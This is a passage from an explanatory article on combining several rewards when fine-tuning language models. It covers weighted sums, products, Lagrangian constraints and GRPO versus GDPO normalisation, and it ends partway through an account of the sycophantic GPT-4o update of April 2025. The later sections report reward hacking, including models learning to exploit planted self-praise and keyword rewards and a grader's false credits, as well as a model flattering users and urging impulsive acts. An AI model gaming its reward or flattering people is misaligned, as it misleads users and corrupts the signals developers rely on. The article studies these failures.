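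If the developer doubles both weights, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[2R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; 2\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Multiplying the whole objective by 2 doesn't change which policy maximizes it, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. In the example, either change moves the shares to 42%, 42% and 16%.

Experiments with reward weights are easy to misread. Tripling the safety weight and leaving everything else alone changes the balance between the rewards, but it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards, so the model moves further from its starting point. Some of the change in behavior may come from this extra movement. Developers can address this by keeping the sum of the weights constant or by comparing models that have moved equally far. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*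 (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the second approach for several of its comparisons. Under GRPO the problem takes a different form, because only the ratios between the weights matter.

### Products

Multiplying the two scores gives A and B a reward of 0 and C a reward of about 0.20. With the same β of 0.1, the trained tutor would give C 79% of the time. A product suits a designer who thinks a response is worthless if it fails completely on either count.

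OpenAI used this rule in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts of

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that clearly breaks the content policy has s = 0 and earns nothing. A borderline violation gets a value in between, so the penalty grows with severity.

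The product is 0 for both a dangerous recipe (h = 1, s = 0) and a blank refusal (h = 0, s = 1), so the reward does not favor the refusal. OpenAI avoided this with a helpfulness score that also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so a good refusal scores above 0. This works only if the grader recognizes good refusals. If h measured only whether the user got what they asked for, every response to a request for a bomb recipe would score close to 0.

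Yuan and colleagues compared this training with OpenAI's older method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse. They trained one model with each method, keeping the two otherwise matched and using a setup like that of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts, usually knowing only the prompt and the two answers. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the old model's, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. Automatic grading on a larger set found the new model slightly less safe on malicious requests, although the researchers argue that these failures were probably less severe.

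These results support the new method as a whole better than they support multiplying h and s. The new method also changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, and it rewarded safe content where the old method rewarded correct refusals. The comparison did not include a model trained on a weighted sum of the same h and s.

Weights don't affect the ranking when scores are multiplied, since (2h)(3s) is just 6hs, so a designer who wants to emphasize one score has to raise it to a power. Adding a constant can change the ranking, so products also need scores with a meaningful zero. If both scores ran from 3 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, A would get 4 × 3 = 12 and C would get 3.45 × 3.45 = 11.9, and C would lose again. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons are therefore a poor fit, because only the differences between them are meaningful and their zero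 is arbitrary. Two negative scores would also multiply to a positive reward.

### Bounded transforms before adding

Wang and colleagues found a way to get a similar effect from reward models. For each prompt, they choose a reference response that is good enough on a given property. They subtract its score from the response's score and pass the difference through the sigmoid function σ, which turns it into the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. They then add the logarithms:

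$$u = \sum_i \ln \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Because u is the sum of the logs of these probabilities, it equals the log of their product. If people's judgments of each property are independent for a given prompt and response, that product is the probability that the response is good on every property. Each term has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, so improving an already strong property raises u very little, while a weak property can lower it a lot.

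Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses. People would prefer the first to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the second 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Summing the raw reward-model scores gives both responses the same total. With a KL coefficient of 1, the transformed sum raises the probability of the first response relative to the second by a factor of about 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

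This formula has no weights, but the designer still sets priorities by choosing the references. A low reference for harmlessness is easy to exceed, so that term flattens out early and training concentrates on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses in their reinforcement-learning runs, after noticing that the best weighted sum also slightly favored helpfulness.

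Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models of 220 million parameters. A response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums. For models that had moved only a little from the starting model, they attribute the advantage mainly to the transform favoring responses that do well on both objectives. The gap was larger in models that had moved further, where the weighted sum also led to reward hacking. The test somewhat favors the transform because it measures the goal the transform was designed for. A designer who would accept a slightly less harmless model for a much more helpful one would need a different test.

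### Switching at a threshold, and other rules

A designer may care about safety only up to a point and about helpfulness after that. Meta's Llama 2 (2023), an early example, was trained on the safety score alone if the prompt was in a safety set or the safety score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score alone otherwise. If we apply this rule to the tutor, with correctness in place of safety, readability in place of helpfulness, and a threshold of 0.4, A gets its readability score of 0, B gets its correctness score of 0, and C gets its readability score of 0.45, so C gets the highest reward.

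Switching makes the reward jump at the threshold, and the reward can fall even though the response has improved. A response with a correctness of 0.39 and a readability of 0 gets 0.39. If the tutor improves its correctness to 0.41 without making it more readable, the reward drops to 0. A low threshold such as Llama 2's keeps this penalty small, and a designer can remove it by ensuring that every response above the threshold outscores every response below it. A conditioned reward is similar in that it counts one reward only once another has reached a threshold.

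*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) compared several combining rules in one setup. One subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores from their average. With a multiple of 1, A and B fall from 0.5 to 0.25 while C stays at 0.45. Another uses the lower end of the scores, which for two rewards is close to taking the lower one, and C again ranks highest. In the experiments, the choice of rule made little difference to the results. This can happen because sensible rules rank many responses the same way. For example, they all rank a response that scores 0.8 and 0.7 above one that scores 0.5 and 0.4. Their rankings differ only when a response scores well on one objective and poorly on another, so the choice matters most when the objectives conflict and the model's responses often fail one of them entirely.

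### Balance on average and balance within each response

The table compares the trained tutor under four settings, all with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average correctness | Average readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 23% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Weighted sum, weights 1 and 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.81 | 0.17 |
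| Product | 10% | 10% | 79% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

About 77% of the answers from the tutor trained on equal weights score 0 on either correctness or readability. Its average scores are still balanced, and slightly better than those of the tutor trained on the product, because they combine answers with opposite faults. But a child who asks one question gets only one answer, and isn't helped if another child's answer has the opposite fault.

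The averages also explain why weighted sums are better than the A, B, C example suggests. Suppose policy P averages 0.9 on correctness and 0.3 on readability, and policy Q averages 0.5 and 0.7. A policy that follows P half the time and Q half the time averages 0.7 and 0.5, which is halfway between them. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line from P to Q. So if any mixture is allowed, the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At any point on the Pareto front of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

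In the tutor's case, giving A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats C's 0.45 on both. So C isn't on the Pareto front of averages, and a designer who cares only about averages loses nothing if a weighted sum doesn't select C. A designer has reason to prefer C only if they care about how individual answers score.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that the argument also holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If each objective includes the penalty, and the policy can take any form, every point on the front can be reached with some set of weights. However, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced outcomes. In the example, raising the weight on correctness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases A's share from 38% to 74%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the share only from 97% to 99%. Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate how fast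 the outcome changes with the weights, and choose more closely spaced weights where it changes quickly.

Real training doesn't fully meet either assumption. In principle, a language model can mix two kinds of answer by letting the first few words decide which kind follows. A small model, or one in which training adjusts only a few parameters, may not have the capacity to do both kinds well. The set of policies it can represent is then no longer convex, and some of the best trade-offs may lie where the trade-off curve bends inward, so that no weighted sum of the rewards selects them.

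Training also proceeds in small steps and may never reach the maximum. Suppose one small change to the model would raise correctness by 10 units and lower readability by 5, and another of the same size would raise both by 1. With equal weights of one half, training favors the first change because it raises the total by 2.5, while the second raises it by only 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point out that weighted training can miss directions that improve every objective. They correct each step toward the objective that is doing worst, but limit the correction so that an objective with a small weight can't dominate. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarizing and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. They prove that training with this correction still converges to a point where small steps can't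 improve the weighted loss. The correction therefore changes the path that training takes, which in a large network can affect where it ends up.

### Constraints with learned multipliers

A designer may find it easier to name a minimum than a weight. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even mean. *Safe RLHF* (2023) was an early method of this kind for language models. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and maximizes average reward while keeping average cost within a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem, apart from the KL penalty, as

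$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

Training replaces the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and maximizes the average of r − λ(c − d). During training, λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, so harmful responses lose more reward. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for relatively more.

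*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, updates λ using a moving-average estimate of the current cost. It also includes the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost, and divides both terms by 1 + λ so their weights always add to 1. A rising λ therefore shifts weight from the reward to the cost without weakening the KL penalty.

λ multiplies the cost as a weight would, so the method amounts to a weighted sum whose weight the algorithm finds. Like any weighted sum, it doesn't require each response to do well on every objective. Suppose the tutor must maximize average correctness while averaging at least 0.4 on readability. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. It averages 0.6 on correctness and exactly 0.4 on readability, and never gives C.

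A limit on average cost can allow seriously unsafe responses. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a stricter definition, counting a response as safe only if its own cost is at most 0. *Safe RLHF* also doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes. That paper requires the model to meet its limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to *Safe RLHF* that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

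Agnihotri and colleagues (ICML 2026) apply constraints directly to preference data, without reward models. They maximize how often people would prefer the policy's responses on a primary objective, while keeping that rate at or above a minimum on each other objective. Their exact solution has the same exponential form as the solution for a weighted sum, with the multipliers replacing the weights. Because they estimate preferences from limited data, they apply each minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

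They also concede that developers rarely know what minimum to set, so their algorithm resets each minimum at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of what the model achieved a little earlier. This saves developers from searching for the right levels, but it loses much of the appeal of a constraint, which was that developers could decide in advance what level was acceptable.

On a 7-billion-parameter model trained for helpfulness, humor and harmlessness, the method reached normalized scores of 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. PARM, a rival method that takes the desired weights as an input, reached 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so it did worse on helpfulness and humor but better on harmlessness. Ordinary training for helpfulness alone reached 0.76 on helpfulness but −0.42 on humor and −0.23 on harmlessness, which shows how much training for one objective can hurt the others.

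### Can one number express every goal?

All of these methods give each response a single number at each step of training. Reinforcement learning researchers have long disputed whether that is enough. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximizing a reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They said a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expected that a solution to the general problem would also cover those cases.

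Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They point out that no weighted sum favors solutions in a concave part of the Pareto front, which is where C lies if the tutor has to pick one response and stick to it. Some goals, such as a strict priority of one objective over another, may be impossible to represent as a single number. They also argue that a system that learns about each objective separately can adapt when its owner's priorities change, while one that has only seen the total has to learn again.

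In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider goals that rank policies by their average score on each of several rewards. They prove that a single reward function can produce the same ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces it.

In the tutor example, suppose the designer ranks policies by the lower of their two average rewards. Always giving A or always giving B scores 0, while giving each half the time scores 0.5, so the mixture ranks above both. But under any single reward, the mixture's average is halfway between the reward for A and the reward for B. It can't be higher than both, so no single reward reproduces the designer's ranking.

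Skalse and Abate say a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, a single reward could do this for any policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way. They prefer the stricter test because training in complex settings seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That seems right for language models, since developers routinely stop training early and choose among imperfect versions.

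The theorem, however, covers only goals about the average of each score, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's product of scores. A tutor that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both scores, but its average product is 0. The product gives each response one number, which makes it an ordinary single reward.

For fine-tuning, then, Silver and colleagues have the better case when a designer can judge each response by itself and isn't limited to a weighted sum when combining scores, but Vamplew and colleagues do for goals about the model's behavior as a whole. One such goal is that the tutor refuse at most 2% of ordinary questions, since whether one more refusal is acceptable depends on how many others there are. No fixed score for a refusal can rank every possible tutor by that standard, though a multiplier that adjusts during training may still produce a tutor that meets it.

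## Why do reward weights often fail to set the intended priorities?

UPO gave safety 19 times the weight of readability (0.95 versus 0.05), but a difference in readability could still easily outweigh a difference in safety. Suppose the toxicity classifier gives nearly every response a safety score between 0.98 and 1, while readability scores range from 0 to 1. Between two typical responses, safety can then change the total by at most 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, while readability can change it by up to 0.05. To prevent readability from outweighing safety, the developer would have to raise the safety weight above 0.98, assuming the two weights still sum to 1.

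The weight does work as intended on seriously unsafe responses. A response with a safety score of 0.1 loses 0.855 compared with a perfectly safe one, far more than readability can make up. But this penalty affects training only if the policy sometimes produces such responses.

### The spread of each reward

How much a reward influences training depends on its weight and on how many points separate the responses to the same prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work this out for GRPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group of responses is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

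$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. With weights, the numerator becomes wᵢσᵢ. Two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training mostly ignores the first one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with several rewards in which one of them supplies about 91% of the variance of the total.

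Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained 3-billion-parameter models to translate, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. In English-to-Japanese training, the readability score varied more. Llama-3.2-3B learned to leave the text in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words. When they trained the same model to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them reduced that share to 5.6%.

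They also tried repairing the readability reward by adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language. Plain GRPO then produced non-Chinese text only 1.2% of the time. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 71.5% of comparisons, against 74.0% with separate scaling. Without the penalty, these win rates had been 33.2% and 71.7%. So most of the damage came from a loophole in the readability reward, which did much more harm because of the mismatch in spread between the rewards.

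A developer can correct for differences in the rewards' spread without changing the training algorithm. In another run, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older dataset, and kept those numbers fixed throughout training. The results were only slightly worse than with scaling within each group, and the model didn't exploit the readability score. They conclude that using a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every prompt. However, the fixed numbers can be wrong for a different kind of text, and they go out of date as the policy changes.

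### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards before normalising them. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Ichihara and colleagues had published the same step four months earlier, with equal weights. For response j, it gives

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

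GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge without this step. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to train models that modify molecules, also found the step important for stable training.

NVIDIA's basic example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The table gives the advantages before the batch step. The standard deviations use one less than the number of responses as the divisor, as in NVIDIA's figures.

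| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±1 | ±1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |

When GRPO compares a response with a complete failure, the response gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) likewise notes that, with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. GDPO doubles the advantage when one response wins on both rewards, which seems right.

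GDPO separates fewer cases than an example from Liu and colleagues suggests. In the example, three responses all total 1, but the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward alone. But with equal weights, the advantages add up to 0.58 − 0.58 for each of the first two responses and −1.15 + 1.15 for the third, so all three totals are still zero.

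GDPO mainly changes how much each reward counts relative to the others, which now depends on how many responses pass. If 8 of 16 responses to a prompt pass a yes-or-no check, the advantage for a pass is 1.94 higher than for a failure. If 15 of 16 responses to another prompt pass, the gap is 4, with an advantage of 0.25 for each pass and −3.75 for the single failure. The designer's weight multiplies these advantages, so the same weight counts about twice as much on the second prompt as on the first.

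Whether that helps depends on what the rare failure is. Suppose the tutor writes 16 answers, half of them correct, and one of the correct answers lacks a closing tag. Both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right layout | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, right layout | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct, missing tag | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GDPO pushes the policy away from the correct answer with the missing tag almost four times as hard as from a wrong answer. The developer would want that if the rare failure were a recipe for a poisonous gas, but probably not for a missing tag. To rank the correct answer above the wrong ones, the developer would have to cut the layout weight below about 0.48. With a plain sum, any weight below 1 would be enough.

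Correlated rewards also distort the effect of the weights, even when every reward has the same spread. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that under GDPO, positively correlated rewards raise each other's influence on the total. Suppose a developer gives equal weights to correctness, short sentences and easy words, and the last two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but are uncorrelated with correctness. The developer has in effect counted readability nearly twice, so the combined advantage has a correlation of 0.84 with each readability reward and only 0.47 with correctness.

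### What other groups found about GDPO

Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (*BalCapRL*, 2026) trained models to describe images, using continuous scores for precision, coverage of a reference caption, and quality of language. They prove that if the other responses in a group stay fixed, GRPO gives a response the same advantage for every combination of scores with the same total. This extends NVIDIA's observation beyond yes-or-no rewards, but it doesn't show an error in GRPO, because a designer who chooses a weighted sum has already decided that responses with equal totals are equally good. GDPO also reduces each response to one number, so it must give some different combinations the same advantage.

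The experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model is better evidence. Training with plain GRPO made captions worse on all three benchmarks, while normalising each reward separately improved them on all three. Captions averaged 131 tokens before training, 96 after plain GRPO and 203 after training with separate normalisation. A very short caption contains few false claims, so plain GRPO may have increased precision at the expense of coverage.

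*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026, mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences) repeats NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment, in which a model learns to call software functions in a required format. It uses a newer version of the benchmark, so only comparisons within each row of the table are meaningful.

| Test and model size | Measure | Untrained | Rewards summed first | Each reward normalised first |
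|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 3B | accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5B | accuracy | 31.3% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| He and colleagues, tool calling, 3B | accuracy | 34.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Ye and colleagues, captions, 3B | DCScore, for correctness and completeness | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
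| Ichihara and colleagues, translation into Chinese, 3B | wins against the untrained model | 50% | 33.2% | 71.7% |

Separate normalisation did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception is He and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter run, where GDPO finished 0.7 points behind GRPO. They averaged four evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so a gap that small could be noise. Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy held its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down when the researchers summed the rewards before normalising them.

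Dividing by the standard deviation causes the ties in NVIDIA's example, but leaving that step out can stop a model from learning the correct format. When Liu and colleagues left it out in the tool-calling task with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy hardly changed, at 29.3%, but none of the responses had the correct format. The rate was 4.7% for the untrained model and 76.3% with ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

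The rewards' different ranges may also have contributed. In this task, correctness ranged from −3 to 3, while format was either 0 or 1. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation scales up the differences in format to give advantages of the usual size. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the differences in correctness on other prompts. If this explanation is right, the failure is specific to rewards with very different ranges, which would be consistent with DeepSeek-V3.2 also omitting the division.

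### Rewards that are easier to earn

Weights can fail even when both rewards have the same range. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with two rewards of 1 or 0, one for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. A model can shorten its answers much more easily than learn to solve harder problems. In a similar run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

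Liu and colleagues then tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On AIME 2024, the share of answers over the length limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Lowering the weight should have raised this share, but it didn't consistently rise between 0.75 and 0.5. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

Under GRPO, part of the reason may be that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a reward's weight. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong and half of them are short. Length alone then determines the advantages, and lowering its weight leaves them at ±0.97. It isn't clear how often this happened in NVIDIA's runs, because their setup filtered out some uninformative prompts.

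The cancellation can't explain GDPO's results, because GDPO applies the weight after normalising each reward. A simpler explanation for both methods is that even a small weight will eventually push the policy to meet the length limit on most problems if it can do so without giving up a correct answer. With a weight of 1, under 3% of AIME answers broke the limit, so moderate changes in the weight may not have been large enough to matter.

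What worked better was a conditioned reward. The policy earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response has at most 4,000 tokens and } r_{\text{correct}} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the ordinary length reward and equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get a total reward of 1. Conditioning the length reward on correctness lowers the short wrong answer's total to 0 and leaves the long correct answer's at 1. An answer that is both short and correct gets 2. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, the length reward has no effect, so the policy earns no extra reward by giving up on a hard problem to be brief.

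| Results on AIME 2024, 7B model | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods scored below the starting model, so GDPO's lead over GRPO there means only that it lost less accuracy. Conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, to 2.3 points above the starting model, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit by 12.1 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2.3 points is less than one extra problem solved. The changes on four other mathematics benchmarks were smaller, from −0.4 to 1.9 points. The clearer success is that the model kept roughly its original accuracy while writing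 far fewer long answers.

Conditioning also made the weights work more predictably. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25, answers over the limit became steadily more common.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and successful training runs, suggests that making one reward conditional on another can matter more than normalising them. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with five rewards, including rewards for answering correctly, grounding answers in sources, and limiting the cost of searching. His best version summed the rewards but made the credit for searching well depend on the answer being correct. He then tried four versions that normalised each reward separately, and none did better. He attributes this to correlations between the rewards, since an agent that searches well also tends to ground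 its answers well and spend more.

Verma's result is weak evidence against GDPO because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. He also says that his method is distinct from NVIDIA's, although both start by normalising each reward within the group. His result still fits the idea that separate normalisation helps less once a reward has the right conditions built in.

The choice of threshold in a conditioned reward can matter a lot. Ye and colleagues gave credit for good language only if a caption's length fell within a set range relative to the reference. With an upper limit of three times the reference length and no lower limit, captions shrank to 80 tokens. With a range of half to twice the reference length, they averaged 203 tokens and scored far better for correctness and completeness. Raising the upper limit back to three times increased the average to 313 tokens.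 Correctness and completeness improved slightly, but the captions did much worse in head-to-head comparisons with other models' captions.

A developer who makes one reward conditional on another also has to choose correctly which depends on which. For the tutor, counting readability only when an answer is correct is sensible. Counting safety only when an answer is correct would be a serious mistake, because a wrong answer that told a child to mix bleach with another cleaner would score the same as a harmless wrong answer.

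### Priorities that shift during training

It isn't always obvious in advance which reward is easier. When He and colleagues trained with GRPO and equal weights on the tool-calling task, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and format only began to improve quickly around then, even though a format check looks easier than calling the right function with the right arguments.

Once the policy has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences in that reward may be mostly noise, and GDPO enlarges them to the same size as real differences in the others. Take four answers from the tutor, of which only the first is correct. All four are about equally readable:

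| Answer | Correctness | Readability | Plain sum | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.50 |

The only correct answer now ranks below a wrong one because of a readability difference too small for a child to notice. He et al. use a similar example, and another in which the noise causes GRPO to err instead.

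One remedy, SAW, recalculates the weights at every step. It makes each reward's weight proportional to that reward's coefficient of variation across the batch (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A reward that nearly every response earns has a high mean and a small standard deviation, so its weight falls, and training concentrates on the rewards that still vary.

On tool calling, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with the 3-billion-parameter one. On summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the score from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20, although the grader was the same model in training and evaluation. These gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, whereas a rival method that compares the gradients of the rewards added about 160% to 190%.

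SAW has its own problem with scale. If half the tutor's responses score 1 on a readability check and the other half score 0, the coefficient of variation is 1. Adding 1 to every score keeps the ranking of responses the same but lowers the coefficient to 0.33, so the reward loses much of its weight. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that they tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

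SAW could do harm when one of the objectives is safety. If 99% of responses pass a safety check and half pass a readability check, SAW gives safety only about 9% of the weight, because almost all responses already pass. GDPO instead puts more emphasis on rare failures. If one response in 16 to a prompt is unsafe, GDPO gives that response a safety advantage of −3.75. Neither method accounts for how bad a failure is, so the developer has to. SAW allows this through a fixed priority that multiplies its changing weight, but in the first example, safety's priority would have to be about 10 times readability's to make the two weights equal. He and colleagues didn't include a safety reward in either of their tasks, so they haven't tested how SAW handles rare but serious failures.

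## What happens when one of the rewards is wrong?

A reading-level formula that misjudges one response in a thousand can be accurate enough to evaluate a tutor but not to train one. Suppose it scores answers like "Plants make food by magic" 1 point too high, and the untrained tutor writes such answers 0.1% of the time. The average score on a test set is then too high by 0.001, which is too small to notice. But when the tutor is trained with β = 0.1, an extra point makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. If all responses would otherwise earn the same reward, the bad answers go from 0.1% of the tutor's output to 96%. With β = 1 they would reach only 0.3%, so the damage depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward as well as on the error.

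Many reward errors can't be exploited. If a grader scores every response 0.2 too high, the error has no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. Random noise slows learning but doesn't consistently reward any particular behavior. The harmful errors are tied to something the policy can reliably produce, such as a phrase, a layout or a very short sentence.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the errors of one grader, GPT-4o-mini, before and during training. On medical answers from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of rubric criteria, judged by the majority vote of three stronger models. The researchers then trained the model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and, at regular checkpoints, examined the criteria it had newly credited. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected went from 39% to 65%,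 a worrying rise during training. The 10% and the 39% aren't strictly comparable, since a criterion whose verdict has just changed is more likely to be borderline.

### A deliberately planted error

Usually nobody knows the true quality of a response, so it is hard to tell how much harm a bad reward did. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the error themselves. Their reward was

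$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where r_clean is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if the response has some irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum of a reasonable reward and a wrong one. They tried four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with a 4-billion-parameter model.

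In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the planted reward, and the total reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. Self-praise did the most damage. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was 42.8 before training. It rose to 47.4 after training without the planted error but fell to 36.1 after training with it. The researchers suspect that the model didn't exploit the reward in the other two runs because the feature was so rare that the model hadn't found it yet.

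On the instruction task, the policy began exploiting the favored words at about step 116, the layout at about step 301 and self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was much more common in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in. If so, validating rewards by their early correlation with quality may favor the ones that the policy exploits soonest. The evidence is only six runs on one small model.

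### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met this problem in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to the product's GPT-4o model, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

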